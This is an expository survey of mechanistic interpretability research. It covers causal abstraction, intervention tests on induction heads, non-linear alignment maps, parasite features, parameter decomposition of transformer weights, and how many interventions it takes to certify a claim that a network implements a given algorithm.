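$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

A second hidden layer combines these, and the output works out as

$$y=\max\big(0,\ |a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\big),\qquad a=h_1+h_2,\quad b=h_3+h_4.$$

An output of 0 means yes. The 0.99 term has to be negative, because a positive term would make the network wrongly answer no when neither pair matches. To align the network with the algorithm, we map $h_1$ and $h_2$ together to $B_1$, with $B_1 = 1$ when $h_1 = h_2$, and map $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way. The network's second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

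The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here

- $\mathcal L$ is the low-level model, the network, and $\mathcal L_i$ is the network under the intervention $i$;
- $\mathcal H$ is the high-level model, the algorithm;
- $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables once the model has run;
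- $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables;
- $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same values. The table shows this for the input 1, 1, 0, 1, whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't.

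| Intervention on the algorithm | $B_1, B_2, C$ | Intervention on the network | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | None | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) |
| Set $B_2$ to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Set $h_3, h_4$ to 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |
| Set $B_1$ to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Set $h_1, h_2$ to 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

The stone fails this test because changing its temperature partway through has no counterpart that leads to the right new answer.

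### Admissible translations

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a simple example in which two neurons store two yes-or-no values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at a tilt of 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1+0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2.$$

A third neuron undoes the rotation and fires if both values are 1. When they are, the first two neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60. Suppose a researcher wants to change $x_1$ to 0 and leave $x_2$ at 1, and copies $y_1$ from a run where $x_1$ was 0 and $x_2$ was 1. The neurons then hold 0.34 and 0.60, which decodes to about 0.12 for $x_1$ and 0.68 for $x_2$ instead of 0 and 1. To change only $x_1$, the researcher has to set both neurons, to 0.34 and 0.94, which is a change to a single variable in rotated coordinates.

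Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before the comparison. A translation redescribes the network's variables one-to-one, so it loses no information. They define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under an admissible translation. The abstraction may group the translated variables, as with $h_1$ and $h_2$, and leave some out. In earlier work, Geiger and co-workers had trained a network on the pairs task and found no groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but the algorithm fitted after they rotated the activations of a hidden layer.

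The definition depends heavily on which translations are "admissible", as another of their examples shows. This circuit first computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but that value can be recovered from the circuit's two results, since the answer is yes exactly when both pairs match or neither does. The recovery is one-to-one, so it counts as a translation. Under it, the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm, although setting one of the algorithm's variables may mean replacing a whole function in the circuit. Many people would deny that this circuit compares the second pair. Sutter and co-workers proved in 2025 that, with no limit on translations, the definition is about as permissive as the one Putnam attacked.

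In practice, most researchers assume that linear translations such as rotations are enough, partly because later layers can easily read values stored this way. The assumption fails in some small networks. Csordás and co-workers trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found that a vector's direction stored the symbol and its size stored the position, so a single line held several symbols. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such nonlinear variable in a pretrained large language model.

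### The induction circuit as a causal model

The same definition applies to an induction head. In the sequence 7 4 9 2 7, induction predicts 4. The algorithm has a variable for each token, one for each token's mark, which records the token before it, one for the position whose mark matches the current token, and one for the answer. If we swap the marks on the 4 and the 2, the algorithm predicts 2 instead.

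| Position | Token | Original mark | Mark after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | none |
| 2 | 4 | preceded by 7 | preceded by 9 |
| 3 | 9 | preceded by 4 | preceded by 4 |
| 4 | 2 | preceded by 9 | preceded by 7 |
| 5 | 7 | preceded by 2 | preceded by 2 |
| **Answer** | | **4** | **2** |

The tokens haven't changed, but the matching position is now 4, so the algorithm's answer is 2. If a network implements the algorithm, its output must also change to 2 when a researcher makes the corresponding change to its activations.

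Swapping the previous-token head's outputs at the two positions within one run is risky, because the head may copy position information along with the token. A second sequence, 9 4 7 2 7, avoids this problem. The 4 and the 2 keep their positions, but the 4 now follows a 9 and the 2 follows a 7. The researcher can run the model on this sequence, record the head's outputs at positions 2 and 4, and insert them into the run on 7 4 9 2 7. The query comes from the last 7, so the intervention doesn't change it.

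Other algorithms also predict 4 on the original sequence, and the swap distinguishes standard induction from two of them. A head that always copies the token three places back would still predict 4 after the swap. So would the pointer version of induction, in which an earlier head passes on the *position* of the first 7, because the pointer version doesn't use the marks. Lengthening the sequence to 7 4 9 2 5 7 distinguishes these two algorithms, since the pointer version still predicts 4 but the fixed-distance head predicts 9.

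One successful swap doesn't establish implementation, since the condition covers every intervention in the domain of $\omega$. Some interventions also show that the description of the algorithm is too vague. Suppose a researcher marks both the 4 and the 9 as preceded by 7. A statistical induction head should divide its prediction equally between 4 and 9, whereas an algorithm that uses the latest match should predict 9. "Find the token that followed" describes both algorithms, so anyone who claims that a network implements induction has to say which one they mean.

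Real heads match an algorithm only approximately, as Scherlis and co-workers found when they tested an idealised induction rule. Causal abstraction has approximate versions for such cases, but using them means choosing between accuracy and simplicity. An algorithm with an exception for every oddity of the head would fit better but explain less. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm can be the better explanation even when it is less exact, partly because it lets us describe the head's deviations from it as mistakes.

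On one account, an activation *represents* something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses this information for the task, and the activation can be wrong. The mark on the 2 meets all three conditions in a network that passes the swap test. It normally carries information about which token came before, the later head uses it, and after the swap it is wrong and leads to the corresponding wrong answer. Akyürek and colleagues' probes for the regression weights showed only the first condition.

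### From activations to weights

All of these tests concern activations. In a causal model of a transformer, the activations are the values of the variables, and the weights determine how those variables affect one another. A researcher can show that a head's output acts as a "preceded by" mark without knowing which of its weights produce the mark. The same weight matrix may also serve other functions on other inputs, and some weights have no effect on a given input because the activations have no component in the directions those weights read.

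Saying that the *weights* implement an algorithm therefore makes the further claim that they contain an identifiable part for each step. Elhage and colleagues identified these parts in small attention-only models by multiplying out the matching and copying tables. Larger networks are harder to interpret, so some researchers instead build networks whose algorithm they already know.

Tracr, a tool by Lindner and co-workers, compiles programs into transformer weights, so the algorithm the weights implement is known. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *INTERPBENCH* that the resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same directions. An interpretability method might work on compiled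 networks only because they have these properties.

Gupta and colleagues instead train a network to contain a chosen circuit. They first assign each step of the circuit to a part of the network, such as one attention head. During training, they replace a step's value in the circuit and the matching part's output in the network with the values from another input. They penalize the network when its answer differs from the circuit's. In the induction example, the network would have to learn to answer 2 whenever it receives the marks from 9 4 7 2 7.

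This method, due to Geiger and co-workers, makes no swaps in the parts of the network that have no assigned step, so these parts may still contribute to the answer. For instance, a spare head could learn to copy the token three places back and help on some sequences. Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty, which applies when a swap in an unassigned part changes the answer. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of test succeeded every time on held-out inputs. Parts outside the circuit had much less effect in these models than in models trained with the first penalty alone, where some had a large effect. The weights were also distributed more like those of an ordinarily trained network. The full collection has 86 transformers, 85 with compiled programs as their circuits and one with a simplified version of the circuit for the John and Mary sentences.

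Models with known circuits can be used to test methods that search for circuits. On these models, the evidence clearly favoured ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, over a method that learns which heads and MLPs to keep. Earlier comparisons of the two had been unclear. But the circuits are known only at the level of whole heads and MLPs, and only on inputs from the task, because training did not enforce how a head does its step internally or what happens on other inputs. Training also rewarded the networks for passing interventions, so they are better for testing search methods than for testing whether intervention is the right criterion for implementing an algorithm.

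Language models have recently begun to read and write weights too. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated a study in which Takehi and co-workers had given GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. This time, Claude Opus 5.5 received the middle layers of three character-level transformers, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that Kundu's measurements had identified as the copying head. It also guessed every time that the training text was English, which was right for only one model. Because the embeddings were missing, the weights showed how the network copied but gave few clues to what the symbols were. When Kundu asked Claude to write policies for simple control tasks from scratch, every network it produced implemented a textbook controller, so, like Tracr's compiler, it started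 from an algorithm that someone already understood.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on networks that nobody designed. It splits the trained weights into parts that do separate jobs, without assuming that a job belongs to one head or one neuron. Recent versions write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each term, called a subcomponent, reads a single direction $v_c$ from its input and writes a single direction $u_c$. Any matrix has endless decompositions of this form, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use four. The parts must add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few of them as possible. Each part should be simple. And it must be possible to remove the parts that an input doesn't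 need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the network's output.

The last criterion is stricter than it may look. Suppose one part raises a token's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, which could suggest that neither is in use. But removing either one alone changes the prediction, so both count as necessary. Like causal abstraction, the criterion is a condition on interventions, but the interventions are on weights and there is no algorithm to compare the model with. The method finds the parts, and a person still has to work out what they compute.

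In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tried the approach on an induction circuit. Their training sequences consist of random tokens and a special token s, which appears once somewhere and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the first s. In 3 8 s 5 2 s, the answer is 5. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer, then decomposed its six attention matrices.

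| Matrix | Where its subcomponents are mainly active | Number of subcomponents in use |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | The token after the first s | 1 |
| First layer, key | The first s | 1 |
| First layer, value | The first s | 1 |
| Second layer, query | The last s | 1 |
| Second layer, key | The token after the first s | 1 |
| Second layer, value | The token after the first s | 11 |

This is the standard two-step circuit, recovered from the weights without any instruction to look for it. Christensen and Smith think the last matrix needs more subcomponents, about five at a time, because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. To check how the first step finds its target, they removed the position vector from the 5 before the first layer formed its query, and the attention from the 5 to the s fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

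The task is easier than general induction, though, because the repeated token is always s, so the mark only has to record whether s came before. One subcomponent is enough for that, whereas a head that handles any repeated token needs a mark for each possible predecessor. The decomposed model also reproduced the second layer's attention almost perfectly but the first layer's much less well. Most first-layer attention doesn't affect the answer in this task, so a method that keeps only what the answer needs doesn't have to preserve it.

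Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a full but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and a typical token needed 205 of them. The model's second layer has an obvious previous-token head, the first half of an induction circuit, which puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. But the subcomponents responsible, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, extend over several heads in that layer. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them much, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference.

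In this model, more than one head carries out the step "attend to the previous token", though one does it most visibly. These heads also seem to move mostly different information, since they read from largely separate directions in the residual stream, though Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. Matching each step of an algorithm to one head can therefore misidentify the parts that implement it. Removing only the most visible head would underestimate the step's importance, and would also remove whatever that head does with the other 40 per cent of its attention.

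The decomposition is far from exact. Randomly removing the unneeded subcomponents, wholly or in part, raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about what the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. Keeping only the needed ones gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which corresponds to 8 to 12 per cent of training. Removals chosen to do as much harm as possible were worse, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness to such attacks isn't desirable, but by these numbers the fourth criterion holds only loosely.

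Decomposing larger models requires a different compromise. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each subcomponent to a feature, a direction in activation space that is active on a recognisable kind of input. They train the subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix being decomposed, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues judge them by the model's final output. This let them decompose individual matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In an induction head of GPT-2 small, removing one query-matrix subcomponent and its paired key-matrix subcomponent suppressed the head's induction attention pattern. This is causal evidence, from one head in a real language model, that a small, identifiable piece of the weights does the matching step.

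Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their subcomponents were easier to interpret. In one test on Gemma-2 2B, a language model saw five texts, four on which one subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their method and 20 per cent of the time, which is chance, with that of Bushnaq and colleagues. But the network may not separately use a part that people find easy to interpret, and the requirement they dropped was the most direct test of this.

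### Programs as points on a loss surface

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies the relation between programs and continuous parameters mathematically. It starts from Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. A universal machine reads the rules from a tape and carries them out. Murfet and Troiani let it misread each entry of the rules with some probability, so the possible codes, which were separate points, become part of a continuous space, much like the space of a network's weights. They then define a loss that measures how badly a noisy code predicts the correct answers. A program that is always right lies at a minimum of this loss.

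The shape of the loss around that minimum depends on how the program works. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry $i$ makes the answer wrong on input $x$. The curvature at the program is then given by

$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\mathbb E_x\big[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\big],$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the coordinates for two entries of the code, $H$ is a polynomial with the same geometry as the loss, and $\mathbb E_x$ is an average over inputs.

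Suppose there are two entries and two equally likely inputs. In one program, there is one way for an error in the first entry to spoil the first input, and one way for an error in the second entry to spoil the second. In another program, an error in either entry spoils only the first input. Both programs are correct when the machine reads them without errors. Their curvature matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

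The first minimum is curved in every direction, while the second has a flat direction because the two entries have the same effect on the output. A minimum with flat directions is called degenerate. Murfet and Troiani claim that typical programs are highly degenerate, in patterns that reflect their internal structure. One of their examples is a program that corrects its own errors while running, which has a flatter minimum.

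Two algorithms with identical outputs can therefore lie at minima of different shapes, so a Bayesian learner that considers all the noisy codes can favour one. For neural networks this is still a proposal, because the theorems concern Turing machines that run for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. The two versions of induction would make a natural test case, since both predict 4 on 7 4 9 2 7 but store different things along the way. The Turing machine results don't show which version has the flatter minimum in a transformer, so researchers would have to train both and measure it.

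## Can experiments show which algorithm a network implements?

Swapping the "preceded by" marks in 7 4 9 2 7 distinguishes standard induction from the pointer version. But the researcher has to know which activations hold the marks, and usually has to search for them. She also can't list every algorithm that might fit. So even if one algorithm passes the test, another algorithm, or the same one in different neurons, might have passed too.

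### Searching a tiny network completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it on exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They count 56 formulas up to three levels deep that compute XOR, and these can use different intermediate steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" uses an OR and an AND, while "A without B, or B without A" first computes "A without B" and "B without A".

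They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, keeping the labels consistent from layer to layer, and found about 536 labellings per circuit on average. One circuit can have several labellings because the same neuron can be read as different gates. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5 and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5.

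They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when they replaced the neurons' values with values from another input. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that passed these tests perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The count of 85 circuits is less serious than it sounds, because sub-networks that differ by one connection are counted separately. The two algorithms that both passed are a bigger problem. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so its behaviour does little to constrain the explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to about four. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the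 hidden layers grew from two to five neurons.

A language model does many tasks with the same weights, which should rule out some explanations, but it has far more parts in which to find others. The researchers couldn't enumerate the circuits in a model of that size. They trained a network larger than their earlier ones to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few small layers alone.

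### Any algorithm, if the map is free enough

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call it an alignment map and require only that it can be reversed without loss. They proved that, if nothing else restricts the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

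1. One can number the possible inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Its neurons can take the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

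The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which insert values that arise from other inputs. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice.

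The proof builds a map that works roughly like a lookup table. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them. It puts that value in one coordinate and uses a spare coordinate to keep the information that later steps need. If a researcher overwrites the first coordinate, the reversed map looks up the algorithm's new answer and returns activations from which the later layers will produce it. Such activations exist by the third assumption. Without an intervention, the map and its reverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, so the proof needs a network that already solves the task.

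In this construction the map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and turn activations into outputs. A network that solves 7 4 9 2 7 with marks would therefore also count as implementing the pointer version. Swapping the marks wouldn't refute the pointer claim, because that claim uses a different map and is therefore tested by different interventions.

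### Perfect scores on untrained models

A theorem can prove that maps exist without showing that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues used gradient descent to train maps that make the network give the algorithm's answer after each intervention, then measured how often it did so on held-out examples. They compared linear maps, which are close to rotations, with reversible neural networks of increasing size.

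The first task was to decide whether two pairs show the same relation. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons were easy to find in the early layers of a small network and hard to find in the third. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be in particular layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored above 80 per cent.

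The second task used sentences like the one about John and Mary, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it uses that variable to choose the answer. Non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they break the theorem's fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The maps can still score 100 per cent because the score covers only runs with an intervention, in which a trained map can supply the answer itself.

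The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A large non-linear map scored almost perfectly before and after that point, but the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

The theorem no longer applies if the maps must be linear, since a rotation can't store a lookup table. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. A linear search will miss a variable stored in any other way, while an unrestricted search will appear to find it whether or not it is there. Sutter and colleagues say that intuition favours the linear results, but that they can't justify this formally. Some of their linear maps also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these may have learned part of the task.

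### Prediction as a further requirement

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They argue that even a very contrived map gives real control, because interventions through it change the output as the algorithm predicts. They therefore keep a permissive definition of implementation and add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, rather than account for one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

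Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage a pair of arrows once she can tell up from down. This prediction works only if the variable for "same" corresponds to something the child's mind also uses for new items. They think this is a reason to favour simple maps, such as linear ones, although the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks. They cite Huang and co-workers, who found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a language model handled altered versions of a task.

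This is a good answer to lookup-table maps. Extending such a map to a new input requires the network's activations on that input, so the map predicts nothing in advance. Consistent with this, in one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, the map scored low when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data.

However, Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard the maps are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of only one of the three algorithms for the pairs task, the one that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. The score for that algorithm stayed near 50 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small. For the other two algorithms, and for the sentences with names, trained maps worked on held-out examples of the same kind. So the new inputs have to differ substantially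 from those used to fit the map, and the reply gives no rule for how much.

It also doesn't help us choose between equally simple algorithms. Standard and pointer induction predict the same token for any new sequence like 7 4 9 2 7, so predicting the output correctly supports both.

### Spurious pathways in linear maps

Linear maps have a different problem, which *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a thought experiment. Suppose that one direction in a language model's activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Its value is −1 for singular subjects, and any value above 0 produces a plural verb. Now suppose we add a neuron whose value is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one. Its output isn't connected to anything, so the model behaves exactly as before.

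A linear map can define a coordinate at 45 degrees to both the gender neuron and the number direction. Copying that coordinate from a run on "The woman next to the counter" into a run on "The man next to the counter" raises both values by 2, so the gender neuron goes from −2 to 0 and the number direction from −1 to 1. The model then continues with "are". By the intervention test, the model therefore implements a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, although neither English nor the model has such a rule.

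The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two tight, well-spaced groups and another direction steers the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations. In Pythia 1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb.

The second case, unlike the first, concerns a plausible algorithm. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it with high accuracy.

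Two checks suggested that the success was spurious. The researchers first moved activations to many points on the plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. They then removed the plane. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, about the same as when they removed random planes. Other parts of the model may compensate, so the second check isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which makes it hard to believe that the map had found the model's own carry.

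### Different circuits for the same task

Finding two different circuits doesn't establish that a model uses two algorithms either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest form of induction, where a model reads A B C D … A B C and should predict D. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the prompts' tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each model and token condition gave 75 circuits.

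The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer tokens were larger, but the models do not seem to copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits too, so Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each run finds one circuit from a family of interchangeable ones.

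To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memorised pairs after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the same tests then detected the difference. The tests can still miss advantages of less than 1 to 3 percentage points, and they treat each head and MLP as a single unit. They also show only that the circuits do the same job, so all of them could implement either standard induction or the pointer version.

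He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared separately trained networks. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of parts whose activations, when copied from a run with a different answer, switch the output to that answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Thirty recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for the task with John and Mary, while five models that differed from one another only in their random seed needed two. Size also depends on the threshold, and at 95 per cent some of those five needed three heads. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine the circuit, but two networks can do the same calculation even if the result is carried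 by two units in one and three in the other.

### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions a claim about a mechanism requires. Let $D^*$ be the average information that one trial gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false, when the researcher chooses trials as well as possible. If she accepts a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim, the expected number of trials is at least

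$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

Suppose a researcher is testing the claim that swapping a certain set of heads changes the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 95 per cent, $D^*$ is about 0.017, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ she needs about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91 per cent, she needs about 5,200.

When $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a chain without feedback that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so input-output trials can never distinguish them. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

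They tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned language models, predicting how many interventions each claim would need before they ran the experiment. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them. The usual practice of judging a claim by its success rate on a batch of prompts did worse. With 100 prompts, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough takes many more interventions, because the researcher has to test every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in one model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

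A certificate of this kind concerns the result of an intervention the researcher has already chosen. Showing that three heads carry the answer doesn't show how they compute it. The method would also certify a parasite feature as readily as a genuine one, since both pass the same swaps.

### Induction

On ordinary text, several versions of induction usually make the same prediction, because the current token has occurred only once before or the same token has followed it each time. Their predictions differ on the sequence 3 7 4 5 7 2 3 7.

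| Algorithm | Prediction after the last 7 |
|---|---|
| Average over all earlier matches of the current token | 4 and 2, equally |
| Use the most recent match | 2 |
| Match the last two tokens | 4 |
| Recall from the weights that 9 usually follows 7 | 9 |

Real heads may fall between these rows, as Scherlis and co-workers' tests of an idealised head suggest.

Testing the marks and pointer versions requires an intervention. If a researcher trains a map to locate the marks, the map may instead find a parasite feature that changes the prediction. Copying the previous-token head's entire output from a run on 9 4 7 2 7 avoids overfitting because it needs no trained map, but the output may contain more than the mark. If she does need a map, she can fit it on half of the vocabulary and test it on the other half, which a general matching mechanism should pass even though a map that has memorised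 particular tokens should fail. Removing the located marks should also stop the network from copying, a check that the carry variable failed.

### Counting

Gibson and colleagues showed with a simplified network that a statistical induction head and a task recognition head can make nearly the same predictions, even on unfamiliar Markov chains. Testing a network on new chains, which exposes memorising, therefore doesn't show which of the two it uses.

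An intervention on the second attention layer should show whether a network uses an induction head or a task vector. The experiment runs the network on a long sequence that ends in *a* and on a copy that ends in *b* instead, which barely changes the counts. The sequence comes from a chain where the probability of *b* is 0.60 after *a* and 0.25 after another *b*. The second layer's output at the end of the copy then replaces its output at the end of the original. An induction head's output is already the prediction for what follows one particular token, so the probability of *b* should drop from 0.60 to 0.25. A task vector describes the whole chain and the decoder still sees an *a*, so the probability should stay near 0.60.

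Some candidate algorithms differ only in how they smooth the counts. An unusual input such as `a a a b`, where the last token is new, is enough to tell these apart.

### Regression

On ordinary prompts, deep transformers, Newton's method and improved forms of gradient descent all match least squares. The exact algorithms give different answers when prompts contain larger inputs or misleading examples, but trained models tend to depart from least squares on those prompts too. An intervention can test how a model reaches its answer on prompts it handles well.

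Copying activations between two prompts could help distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. The first prompt has the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the second has (1, 3) and (2, 6). The query is 3 in both, so the answers are 6 and 9. After the first layer, the experimenter copies the activations at the two example positions from the second run into the first and leaves the query position unchanged. If the model does gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the query position already holds a prediction of 1.5, and the copied errors are 2.25 and 4.5. If there are enough layers left to finish fitting those errors, they add 6.75, so the answer is 8.25. A model that uses Newton's method to improve an estimate of the inverse, and combines it with the outputs only at the end, should answer 9, because the inverse depends only on the inputs, which are the same in both prompts.

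Repeating the swap after each layer gives a better test than a single swap. If the network runs gradient descent, its answer should fall gradually as the swap comes later, to 7.69 after the second layer and towards 6 after many. Under the other procedure, the answer should stay at 9 until the layer that reads the outputs, then drop to 6. Fu and colleagues compared how fast the error falls from layer to layer, which can't distinguish a fast form of gradient descent from a second-order method. The swap could, provided each example is a single token, as in von Oswald and colleagues' models. But a gradual fall wouldn't prove that the network uses gradient descent, since any method that keeps correcting a running prediction would produce one.
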